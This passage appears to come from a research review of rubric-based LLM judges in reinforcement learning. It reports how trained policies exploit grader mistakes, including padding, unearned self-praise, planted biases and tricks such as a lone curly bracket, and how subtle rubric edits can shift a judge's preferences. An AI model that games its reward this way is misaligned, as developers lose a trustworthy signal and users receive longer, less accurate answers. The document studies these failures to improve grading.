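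- **List of items:** the judge marks each item in a separate call, and a program adds up the results.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model splits the rubric into weighted sub-criteria, and a program tunes the weights on synthetic examples.
- **Prompt optimisation:** a program called DSPy searches for the wording that gives the lowest error on synthetic examples.

The designs were tested on school essays, replies to harmful requests, biology questions and transcripts of agents doing a biology task, though not every design was tested on every task. The table gives the average distance between GPT-4.1's scores and human experts' scores, as a percentage of the scale.

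| | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology questions | Agent transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 13.4 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Metaprompting | 13.1 | 43.6 | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| List of items | – | – | 14.4 | 8.6 |
| Criteria decomposition | 13.6 | 23.5 | – | – |
| Prompt optimisation | 20.2 | 46.9 | 12.2 | 18.8 |

The single rubric was best or nearly best on every task, and Dev and colleagues recommend it as the default. GPT-4.1 using this rubric also came closer to the experts' essay scores than three non-experts did, at less than a thousandth of the cost.

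The report's headline figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, mostly reflects a better model. The baseline was a weaker judge that also used a single rubric, so the figure doesn't compare designs. The table is a fairer test, and it shows small differences on essays and biology questions. Some of the large differences seem to come from one bad prompt. On harmful requests, four different models had almost identical errors of 43.6% or 43.7% with the rewritten rubric, which is unlikely unless the rewrite was faulty. The results are a good reason to test any elaborate grader against a simple one, but they are weaker evidence that complexity itself does harm.

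Smaller models sometimes benefited from more structure. Marking items separately cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology questions from 26.3% to 15.5%. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, also found that marking each criterion in a separate call usually helped when a rubric already had several, though splitting an overall judgment into parts gave no consistent benefit. In a test of how well answers followed instructions, GPT-4o's rank agreement with people was 0.464 with separate calls and 0.167 with a single call, where it tended to answer "yes" to everything. A single overall rating scored higher than both, at 0.536.

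The judge that Mahmoud and colleagues use in training grades the whole rubric in one call, so this weakness could matter in training too. But both studies used older models, and newer judges may handle long lists of criteria better.

### Nine ways a rubric can fail

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubric faults into nine kinds, based on 255 expert annotations of 85 rubrics. The first three in the table affect reliability and the other six affect validity.

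| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "Clear and sufficiently detailed", with no explanation of either |
| Ungrounded verification | Requires correct invoice totals but doesn't list them |
| Non-atomic criteria | One ten-point item for being clear, accurate, complete, concise and engaging |
| Missing criteria | The task asks for a 200-word email with a subject line; the rubric covers only tone and grammar |
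| Rigidity | Accepts only one software library when several would do |
| Redundant criteria | Separate points for clear writing, clarity of prose and being easy to understand |
| Hackability | Points for at least ten pros and ten cons, relevant or not |
| Misalignment | Marks a haiku on its academic citations |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Five points for a memo's filename, one for its recommendation |

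Comparing judges with each other can expose the first three, because they make judges disagree. The other six can leave judges in perfect agreement.

By this definition, a rubric is *hackable* if an answer could easily earn top marks by inflating things like its length or its number of items or citations, without becoming more correct, more relevant or better at doing what the prompt asked. A minimum count doesn't by itself make a rubric hackable. For example, a rubric for five study tips can require each tip to be different and to include a concrete example, so that padding doesn't raise the score.

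There is little evidence on how common these faults are. Aich and colleagues measured only one of them, miscalibrated weighting, in real rubrics, using 60 that experts had written for two benchmarks of AI agents. They had GPT-5.5 play a panel of five experts and judge which criteria were essential, then compared its judgments with the rubrics' weights. Of the 48 rubrics that allowed a comparison, 10 tended to give more weight to the less essential criteria. In some of these cases, the mistake may have been GPT-5.5's rather than the human author's.

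An answer could also fail one essential criterion, meet all the others and still score as much as 95% on an average rubric. This is largely arithmetic, since each criterion in a rubric with twenty equal criteria is worth only 5%. Developers who want an essential requirement to decide the result therefore have to give it a very large weight or make it a condition for passing.

A model cannot reliably find a rubric's faults by reading it. Aich and colleagues damaged sound rubrics in known ways, then showed Claude Opus 4.8 damaged and undamaged rubrics and asked it to name the fault, if there was one. It was right 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. A simple classifier using numerical measurements of the rubrics identified the fault in 75% of the damaged ones, but it relied on comparing each rubric with its undamaged original, which a developer would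 not have.

The usual safeguard is to check the judge's verdicts against human ones on a benchmark, but a faulty rubric can pass that check. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) showed that natural-looking edits to a rubric can leave a judge's benchmark accuracy intact while consistently shifting its preferences on other kinds of prompts. Accuracy on those prompts fell by up to 9.5% for helpfulness and 27.9% for harmlessness, and models trained on the judge's preferences picked up the shift. The researchers deliberately searched for such edits, so these figures show how large the effect can be, not how often ordinary editing causes it. Still, even a small change of wording calls for a new check on the kind of work the rubric will score.

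## How does a model in training exploit the judge's mistakes?

A model in training exploits a judge's mistakes by trial and error. Some of its answers happen to earn credit they don't deserve, and training reinforces them.

A judge can misapply a criterion, for instance by crediting a warning that the answer only hints at. It can also favour something that no criterion mentions, such as a closing line that praises the answer. To exploit misapplied criteria, a policy has to write text that comes close to what each rubric asks for. Adding self-praise is simpler, because the same line works on every prompt.

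### The same rubrics with a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI isolated the effect of misapplied criteria by changing only the judge. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, separately on their 12,519 medical prompts and on 19,806 science prompts, with one run using a weak judge and another using a strong judge for each dataset. Every 25 training steps, the reference panel of three leading models graded the trained model's answers to 300 test prompts. The panel used the same rubrics and scoring formula as the training judge, so any gap between the two scores comes from the judges' verdicts.

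To choose the judges, the team had several candidate models grade the untrained policy's answers and compared their verdicts with the panel's majority. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used. It agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that agreed on 92.1% in both subjects but cost much more to run.

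The 83% agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because most of it comes from criteria that the answers plainly fail. The untrained policy earned only about a quarter of the available medical points by the panel's count. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria, so about a third of the credits it gave were wrong before training began, by a rough calculation.

### The exploitation rate

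A simple count of wrong credits would include those that the untrained policy was already getting. Mahmoud and colleagues wanted to know what training was adding, so they looked only at criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint. The *exploitation rate* is the share of those criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject. For criterion $k$ at checkpoint $t$, let $N_k$ be 1 if the credit is new and $J_k$ be 1 if the whole panel rejects it. Then

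$$\text{exploitation rate}(t) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,N_k\,J_k}{\sum_k w_k\,N_k}$$

where the sums run over all the test prompts. Here is an invented case with a single warfarin answer:

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, step 100 | Training judge, step 125 | Panel, step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends paracetamol as the first choice | 3 | met | met | all accept |
| Warns that ibuprofen with warfarin can cause bleeding | 4 | not met | met | all reject |
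| Advises emergency care for a sudden, severe headache | 2 | not met | met | all accept |
| Advises telling the warfarin clinic if the pain lasts | 1 | not met | met | two reject, one accepts |

The paracetamol credit is old, so it isn't counted. The new credits have a total weight of 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. The panel unanimously rejects only the bleeding warning, which has a weight of 4, so the rate is 4/7, or 57%. A majority rule would also have counted the clinic criterion as wrong and given 5/7, or 71%, so requiring unanimity makes the measure cautious.

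The rate is a share, so it can rise either because the policy is getting more false credits or because it has fewer genuine improvements left to make.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training score rose steeply in both subjects, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. On the medical prompts, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by the middle of the run, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. With the strong judge, the two scores stayed close together throughout.

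The team then repeated the weak-judge medical run with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies. The larger models earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points. So the rise in exploitation isn't limited to small models, at least within this range.

HealthBench provides a check with different criteria and a different grader, GPT-4.1. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues say it lost 25% of its gain, but their scores give a loss of 19%. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316.

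Judging by these numbers, the weak judge seems less destructive than the exploitation rates alone suggest. Even after 450 steps, the policy scored well above the model it started from. But the developer could no longer tell when to stop, because the training judge's score kept rising for hundreds of steps after the real gains had ended. These scores are also all based on rubrics. Judges that compared the answers without a rubric mostly preferred the untrained model, even to models trained with the strong judge.

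*Rubric Dropout* reports the same pattern in its medical and science runs. The policy learned to satisfy the training judge without writing better responses, as measured by a stronger judge that graded its answers to benchmarks from outside the training data. The two papers share an author, so this is not a fully independent replication.

### How much better is the panel than the judges it checks?

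The exploitation rate is only as accurate as the panel's verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel and both training judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally and has a maximum of 100.

| Grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak judge) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong judge) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
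| Individual panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The weak judge is clearly worse than the panel, which supports the main comparison. But the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, matches the experts about as well as the panel does, so these figures give little reason to assume the panel is right when it rejects a credit that judge gave. The 15–28% exploitation rates under the strong judge may therefore include many mistakes by the panel, and they are weak evidence that a good judge still leaves much to exploit.

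Mahmoud and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because all three panel members must agree. That would follow if the members made independent mistakes, but *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, cites a finding that nine leading judges together provide only about two independent votes. The experts also graded answers from older GPT-4 models rather than from the trained policy, whose answers may fool the panel in ways that ordinary answers don't.

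The team did only one training run per setting, so small differences may be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the weak and strong judges, which appeared in both subjects.

### Credit for almost meeting a criterion

To find out how the judges went wrong, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 each disputed criterion with the explanations from both sides and asked it to describe the failure in one sentence. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into categories. The 53,447 wrong credits across the four runs fell into three groups of similar size.

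One criterion from the training data shows how all three work. It requires the answer to state that plasma, the liquid part of the blood, increases more than the red cells do during pregnancy, and that this dilutes the blood. The answers in the table are invented.

| Failure | Share | Answer that wrongly gets credit | What the judge did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound criterion | 36.0% | "Plasma increases more than red cells do." | Ignored the missing point about dilution |
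| Implied content counted as stated | 34.6% | "Pregnancy thins the blood, so a slightly low blood count is normal." | Filled in the comparison between plasma and red cells |
| Loose matching | 29.4% | "Blood volume rises by nearly half during pregnancy." | Accepted a different fact on the same topic |

The most common compound error by far was crediting an answer that met only one of two required conditions, which made up 32.9% of all cases. Accepting too few items in a list was rare. The grading prompt rules out credit for partly met criteria, so about a third of the wrong credits broke a direct instruction. The prompt makes an exception for examples introduced by words such as "including", where one example is enough, which may have made the rule less clear.

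GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of failures was nearly the same for both, and it stayed much the same throughout training and in both subjects. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that these weaknesses belong to rubric grading in general and not to particular models. This is plausible, but their method would tend to produce such a result. They told GPT-5.4 to leave all subject matter out of its descriptions, and three broad categories can hide many differences. If one judge made most of its errors on drug doses and the other on diagnoses, both could still have the same share of errors under "loose matching".

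Developers can prevent the largest group of errors by splitting compound criteria into separate items, whichever judge does the grading.

### Why some mistakes become habits

A judge's overall accuracy doesn't reliably predict how much harm it will do in training. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models on medical, legal and financial rubrics with up to 12 different judges, then had three leading models score the results. On the hardest HealthBench questions, the judges Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3-8B agreed with the leading models about equally well, with an F1 of around 0.76. But the policy trained with Gemma as the judge was among the best, while the one trained with Qwen3-8B did worse than the model before training.

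Cheap judges often did very well in these experiments. Grading with Gemma 4 26B cost $0.45 per thousand answers, compared with $133 for Claude Opus 4.6, and on average Gemma came within about one point out of 100 of the best judge tested. Plesner and colleagues didn't test for exploitation or repeat their runs with controlled seeds, so they can't explain the failures. But their results suggest that a developer doesn't always need an expensive judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that changing the judge while keeping the rubric fixed meaningfully changed the trained policy.

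Whether the model can trigger the judge's errors seems to matter more than how many errors there are. Random errors mostly slow learning down, according to Gupta and Joshi. In one of the studies they review, a model trained on mathematics with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions still reached 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% when every reward was right, but another model collapsed at 30%. In a separate arithmetic experiment, the checker wrongly rewarded answers that contained the word "python". The model could include that word in any answer, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker.

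With rubrics, the criteria change with every prompt, so a grader's mistake about one answer can't do much damage unless the policy learns something from it that also earns reward on other prompts. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested which grader errors carry over to new questions, using models that either answered a factual question or said they didn't know. One grader accepted wrong answers by an arbitrary rule with no pattern. The model memorised the wrong answers that earned reward on the training questions, but on new questions its wrong answers were accepted no more often than chance.

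Errors that covered a whole kind of question had a very different effect, which carried over to new questions. The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that the model answered correctly. The researchers set the grader's verdicts on those 12 by hand. When the grader accepted all 12, the trained Llama model refused only 5% of new questions about former-state capitals that it knew. When the grader rejected all 12, the model refused 90%. A grader that rewarded length also led to longer answers on new questions in all eight runs.

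The three failures that Mahmoud and colleagues describe look like mistakes that carry over from one question to another. Naming the right topic without making the exact claim is a way of writing that can earn undeserved credit on a question about anaemia as easily as on one about warfarin. Longer answers also touch on more topics, and the policy's medical answers became 4.1 times as long under the weak judge and 2.8 times as long under the strong one.

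### Planting a bias in the judge

A judge's bias toward features unrelated to the rubric should carry over into training most easily. Such a bias is hard to study in an ordinary judge because the judge has many biases at once and nobody knows when a policy begins to exploit any one of them. Wang and colleagues avoided both problems by planting a single known bias in the judge of their environment, CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL).

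In CHERRL, one copy of the model Qwen3.5-27B acts as a clean judge and scores each answer against its rubric. A second copy looks only for the chosen feature, and the answer gets a bonus if that feature is present:

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus, 0.5 in the main experiments. The policy, Qwen3-4B, learns from the total, while the researchers record the two parts separately. The bonus is large enough that an answer with a clean score of 0.5 can match a flawless one by adding a sentence of self-praise.

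Wang and colleagues planted four preferences, one at a time:

- **Wording:** particular words or phrases, such as "empower" or an invitation to "feel free" to ask more.
- **Tone:** warm, polite closing remarks.
- **Self-praise:** a statement that the answer is good or meets every requirement.
- **Format:** a rigid three-part structure.

They tested each one on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a collection of instructions with detailed requirements. Real judges have similar weaknesses, though perhaps less severe. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases and found that even strong models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were highly susceptible to several.

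CHERRL tracks two signals to determine when hacking begins. The first is the average gap between the biased score and the clean score. With a bonus of 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that one answer in five receives the bonus. The second is how often simple text-matching rules find the feature in answers with a biased score of at least 0.99. The onset is the earliest step at which both signals, averaged over five steps, have passed their thresholds.

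Since no threshold is obviously correct, the researchers tried 12 combinations, with gaps from 0.08 to 0.12 and shares from 15% to 30%. They took the most frequent result as the onset and reported the earliest and latest as a range. This shows when the shortcut takes hold, but their definition of reward hacking also requires real quality to stall or fall, which this method doesn't measure. In the runs they count as hacked, though, the clean score did level off or decline while the biased score kept climbing.

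| Training data | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Onset step (range) | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | 23.7 |
| | Format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | 27.3 |
| | Wording | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) | 27.3 |
| | Tone | – | No hacking | – |
| HealthBench | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | 36.1 |
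| | Wording | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | 44.4 |
| | Tone | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | 43.2 |
| | Format | – | No hacking | – |

### Why the policy finds some biases early

The onset ranges from step 68 to step 478, although every feature earns the same bonus. Wang and colleagues explain this by how closely a feature goes together with good answers early in training. They measure it with an *odds ratio* over the first 60 steps, counting an answer as successful if its clean score is above 0.5. Write $p_s$ for the share of successful answers that contain the feature and $p_f$ for the share of unsuccessful ones that do. Then

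$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_s/(1-p_s)}{p_f/(1-p_f)}$$

If 5% of successful answers and 9% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the odds ratio is about 0.53, where 1 would mean no association. When the ratio is high, training on the rubric reinforces the feature along with the good answers that contain it. When it is low, training on the rubric discourages the feature, and the bonus must first overcome that pressure.

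Within each dataset, a lower odds ratio goes with a later onset, without exception. But there are only three hacked runs per dataset, and chance alone would give a perfect order in both about once in 36 tries. Wang and colleagues also say the relationship holds for other bonus sizes, but their figures don't support this. With a bonus of 0.3, wording on HealthBench had a lower odds ratio than format on VerInstruct (0.79 against 0.88), so it should have surfaced later, but it surfaced at step 133 and format at step 316. The same reversal occurs with a bonus of 1.0. These comparisons are between different datasets, which may matter, but they suggest the odds ratio is a rough guide at best.

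*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) proposes a simpler predictor called *exposure*, which is how often the starting policy produces a pattern multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step, 4% of them merely assert that they are correct, and the judge accepts 60% of those. Then about six answers per step push the policy towards empty assertions.

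Their experiments used mathematics problems with reference answers instead of rubrics, and 14 known tricks for fooling the judge, such as answering with a lone curly bracket. The tricks were so rare in the policy's natural output that it didn't exploit any of them within 300 steps, so the researchers added them to its preliminary training at controlled rates. The policy then exploited a trick in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the trick with the highest exposure. Predictions based only on the judge's acceptance rate would have been right in only 6 of those 12 runs.

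Exposure also explains why a more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. One judge was 97.9% accurate on ordinary answers and another was 93.3% accurate. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs but the other judge in only one, because the more accurate judge accepted certain tricks far more often. All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. Few honest answers earn a reward there, so a successful trick stands out from its group and gets about 2.6 times the advantage it would get on an easy problem. Rubrics usually give partial credit, which may weaken this effect.

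CHERRL gives its bonus whenever the feature appears, so by this account the onset should depend mostly on how common the feature is at the start. The odds ratio doesn't measure frequency, since even an extremely rare feature can have an odds ratio of 1. Both explanations may be partly right, but Lyu and colleagues have better evidence for theirs because they set the frequencies themselves. However, their policy had only 1.5 billion parameters, and nobody has repeated the test with rubrics.

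Wang and colleagues also use rarity to explain the two settings where no hacking appeared. On HealthBench, where a kind closing remark is natural, the policy exploited the tone bias sooner than any other, but it never did so on VerInstruct. It adopted the three-part format slowly on VerInstruct and never on HealthBench. The researchers suspect that longer training would have led to hacking in both settings, though they didn't test this. The same flaw in a judge can therefore be harmless on one set of prompts and serious on another.

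### Why some biases spread slowly

Once the policy has found a bias in the judge, it usually exploits that bias quickly. In five of the six hacked runs, the shortcut's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of the onset. The exception was the run with the format shortcut on VerInstruct.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the three-part format was hard for the policy to write. To check, they asked Qwen3-4B for each feature 300 times. It succeeded every time with wording, 98.7% of the time with tone and 95% with self-praise, but only 66% with format. During training, the share of answers with the format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. On HealthBench, the share with the favoured wording went from 20% to 60% in fewer than 30 steps at every bonus size.

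The explanation is reasonable, but it rests on one bias that one small model was slow to exploit. If it is right, a stronger policy would exploit such a bias faster, because it could write the required pattern more easily.

### What the exploitation cost

In the table, the VerInstruct runs are scored on IFBench, a test of precise instruction following, and the others on HealthBench. Before training, Qwen3-4B scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench. Training with the clean judge alone raised both scores. All three hacked VerInstruct runs ended below the untrained model. On HealthBench, the policies that learned favoured wording or a warm tone kept a small part of the gain, while the self-praising policy ended well below its starting score.

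Self-praise was the last bias to appear, but it did the most damage on both datasets. A developer who tested the judge with a 400-step run would have missed it, so a long period without visible problems doesn't show that a run is safe.

The clean judge is also a model and may have biases that the policy exploited unnoticed. Two of the researchers graded answers from 24 sampled training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. This agreement is close enough to follow a trend, but the check was small and the graders knew the study's purpose. The main results also come from one run per setting.

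Other LLM judges didn't always give lower scores to the damaged policy. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which an LLM judge compares pairs of answers, the policy that had learned to praise itself on VerInstruct scored 10.5, while the policy trained with the clean judge scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge favored some of the same habits that the planted bias had rewarded.

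## Can a rubric be gamed when the judge applies it correctly?

A rubric can be gamed even when the judge gets every verdict right, because answers can gain points while getting worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover. There is good evidence of this in medicine. The evidence is weaker elsewhere, because judges disagree about whether the trained model's answers are worse.

### The same answers with and without the rubric

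Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this failure in the medical run with the strong judge, where grading mistakes were less of a problem. They took the model's answers to 500 prompts from before and after training, and had their panel of three leading models compare each pair with and without the rubric. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. The training judge's mistakes can't explain the 85.8% result, since the panel reached its own verdicts. Among the 432 prompts where neither comparison ended in a tie, the panel's preference reversed on 304.

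The judges without the rubric also rated every answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. The table shows how their average ratings on the medical test prompts and on HealthBench changed with training.

| | Medical test prompts | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
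| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| **Overall** | **−1.02** | **−0.24** |

The trained model covered more material but did worse at almost everything else. On HealthBench, its answers lengthened less than on the test prompts, and the losses were smaller. Only a third of the prompts where both comparisons had a clear winner showed a complete reversal.

The decline was also milder in science. The model trained with the strong judge won 37.6% of comparisons judged without the rubric, and its overall rating fell by only 0.31. The overall rating of the model trained with the weak judge fell by 1.65 in science and 2.26 in medicine. Better grading alone therefore removes much of the damage, but not all of it.

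In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeated the medical experiment with the same starting model and prompts but a different training judge. The result was more extreme, with GPT-5.4 preferring the trained model's answer only 3.1% of the time when it judged without the rubric. In science the figure was 38.6%, very close to the earlier one.

In one of their sample answers, about cough medicine for allergies, the trained model gave a reasonable answer, signed off with "Stay well!", and then started again with the same material several times. On a calculus problem, it found the correct answer and then added a "verification" step based on a false claim, which contradicted that answer. Repetition is a much cruder fault than a gradual loss of accuracy, and it probably accounts for part of the 3.1%.

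### Why adding material pays

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the reversal to what the rubrics reward. They had a model sort 12,956 criteria from the 500 medical rubrics. Criteria that check that something is present carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that check that something is absent carried 8.6%. About half of the total weight was for making a specific statement, another 18% was for listing things, and only 3.6% was for being correct throughout.

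Their explanation is that a rubric's author can list the facts, warnings and formatting that a good answer should contain, but can't list every way an answer might mislead, ramble or be subtly wrong. Training raised the share of presence-based criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can add these to almost any medical answer without knowing more medicine.

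Suppose the warfarin patient asks again which painkiller is safe, and a rubric gives nine of its ten points for content and one for accuracy. A short answer recommends paracetamol and warns against ibuprofen and aspirin. A long answer says the same, then adds some causes of headaches, advice to rest and see a doctor, and a false claim that people on warfarin must never eat green vegetables. They only need to keep the amount steady.

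| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends paracetamol as the first choice | 3 | met | met |
| Warns that ibuprofen and aspirin raise the risk of bleeding | 2 | met | met |
| Lists at least three causes of headaches | 1 | not met | met |
| Mentions measures other than drugs | 1 | not met | met |
| Mentions that diet can affect warfarin | 1 | not met | met |
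| Advises seeing a doctor or pharmacist | 1 | not met | met |
| Contains no false medical statements | 1 | met | not met |
| **Score** | | **0.6** | **0.9** |

Every verdict is correct, yet the worse answer scores much higher. Its false claim about vegetables doesn't lower its score, because the claim earns the point for mentioning diet and loses the one for accuracy. Further errors don't lower the score either, since the accuracy point is already lost. Even while the accuracy point is still intact, adding a sentence that is 90% likely to be false raises the expected score if it earns a one-point criterion, because it gains a full point and loses 0.9 on average.

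Much the same thing happens with real medical rubrics. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without saying anything useful about it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, less than the change from paraphrasing the answer.

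### Is the imbalance really the cause?

The evidence from Mahmoud and colleagues is correlational, as they acknowledge. When they followed individual prompts through training, answers that met more presence-based criteria also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), make more claims (0.44) and make more false claims (0.20). But the share of claims that were false was uncorrelated with the number of these criteria met (−0.01). The policy seems to have made more errors mainly because it made more claims.

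This affects how to interpret the fall in factual correctness. The judges' instructions base that rating on the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four. If 5% of claims are false, an answer with 20 claims contains one error and gets a 5, while an answer with 60 claims contains three and gets a 3. The rating can therefore fall by two points even if the share of false claims stays the same. On the few criteria that directly test whether an answer is correct, the trained model did slightly better than before. Still, a patient is worse off reading three false statements than one.

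If the imbalance causes the damage, correcting it should help. Ryu and colleagues tried two obvious corrections. Giving more weight to the existing absence-based criteria raised the trained policy's win rate against the untrained model from 3.1% to 8.5%. Adding two general criteria to every rubric, that every part of the answer is necessary and that every claim is correct, raised it from 3.1% to 4.3%. The policy then met even fewer of the original absence-based criteria than it did after ordinary training.

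One likely reason is that a yes-or-no criterion provides little training signal when answers are long. If all 16 answers to a prompt contain an error, they all fail the accuracy criterion, and raising its weight doesn't change any GRPO advantage. Changing weights also can't fix loose wording. *MetaRubric* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that an answer "considers the patient's location". An answer that only mentions regional differences gets credit whatever the weight, although the criterion's author wanted it to ask where the patient lives.

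Ryu and colleagues got far better results when they combined the rubric score with the share of sentences that were both necessary and correct, and the win rate rose to 68.0%. This supports the idea that the original reward lacked a penalty for unnecessary and false material, and suggests that the penalty has to grow with the amount of such material. However, the new reward targets much the same qualities that the judges' instructions emphasise, so some of the improvement comes from training on what the test measures.

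*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a different cause. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and had one judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, score the answers on two sets of HealthBench criteria. On the criteria specific to each conversation, the score rose from 26.6 to 32.1. On the criteria that physicians agreed on, which cover whether the answer suits the person and the situation, it fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Under one of them, advice to seek emergency care should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from doing so.

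The paper blames the weighted sum. When points simply add up, a reminder to drink water can help make up for a wrong decision about whether the patient needs a hospital. To test this, the researchers kept the wording of the criteria and changed other parts of the reward:

| Reward used in training | Score on the physicians' criteria |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
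| Weighted sum, important criteria tripled | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, maximum answer length halved | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, one criterion added for suitability | 34.2 |
| Criteria in groups that pay only if all are met | 34.9 |
| One overall rating based on the whole checklist | 36.7 |
| Overall rating, with the suitability criterion added | 44.1 |

Adding a criterion for something the rubric had left out recovered 8.2 of the 28.1 points lost, and combining the criteria in groups recovered 8.9. The best combination recovered nearly two-thirds of the loss. So the missing content and the weighted sum both seem to contribute to the loss, but neither explains all of it.

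The extra criterion covers almost the same things as the physicians' criteria, so its success is less surprising. It also accounted for between a sixth and a third of each rubric's total weight, which may be why it worked better than the general criteria in *Eat Your Precision*.

### Rubrics that discourage caution

Penalising more faults doesn't make a rubric complete, because the penalties can have side effects. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, describes one. Moonshot trained K2, one of its Kimi models, partly with general rubrics that favour short, direct answers. The rubrics forbid opening compliments and any explanation of why the response is good, which should discourage the kind of self-praise that Wang and colleagues planted as a shortcut.

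The rules also forbid disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", and they favour a single clear recommendation. They penalise empty hedging but do nothing to protect justified doubt. Moonshot warns that the rules "may favor responses that appear confident and assertive", even when a question has no clear answer, and that the model may sometimes overstate its certainty. The company gives no measurements, so this side effect is plausible but not demonstrated. It is almost the reverse of the problem in the medical rubrics.

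Some developers leave out absence-based criteria on purpose, which accounts for part of the imbalance. *Rubricon* (2026), a system that writes and refines rubrics, reasonably flags criteria such as "Does not fabricate data" as weak, because an answer that says nothing passes them automatically. It favors criteria that require the answer to use the figures in the prompt.

The 90-to-9 split describes one widely used collection, RubricHub, and other rubrics may be considerably better balanced. *ARES* (2026), which also generates rubrics automatically, requires every rubric to include both kinds of criteria. Gunjal and colleagues wanted factual correctness to outweigh style. In HealthBench, absence-based criteria carry 22.5% of the weight.

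### Are the longer answers really worse?

The case against the trained models depends heavily on judges that were not given the rubric but were given other criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues told them to rate conciseness and relevance, which both count against padding, and to put a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. LLM judges usually favour long answers, so these instructions may correct that bias or overcorrect it.

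The choice of instructions can greatly change the outcome. In one variant that Ryu and colleagues tested, the trained model beat the untrained one in 20.7% of comparisons under these instructions and in 88.6% under another team's.

Different judges can also disagree under the same instructions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used two models as judges to compare answers in four subjects. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model's answers, excluding ties and cases where swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict.

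| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

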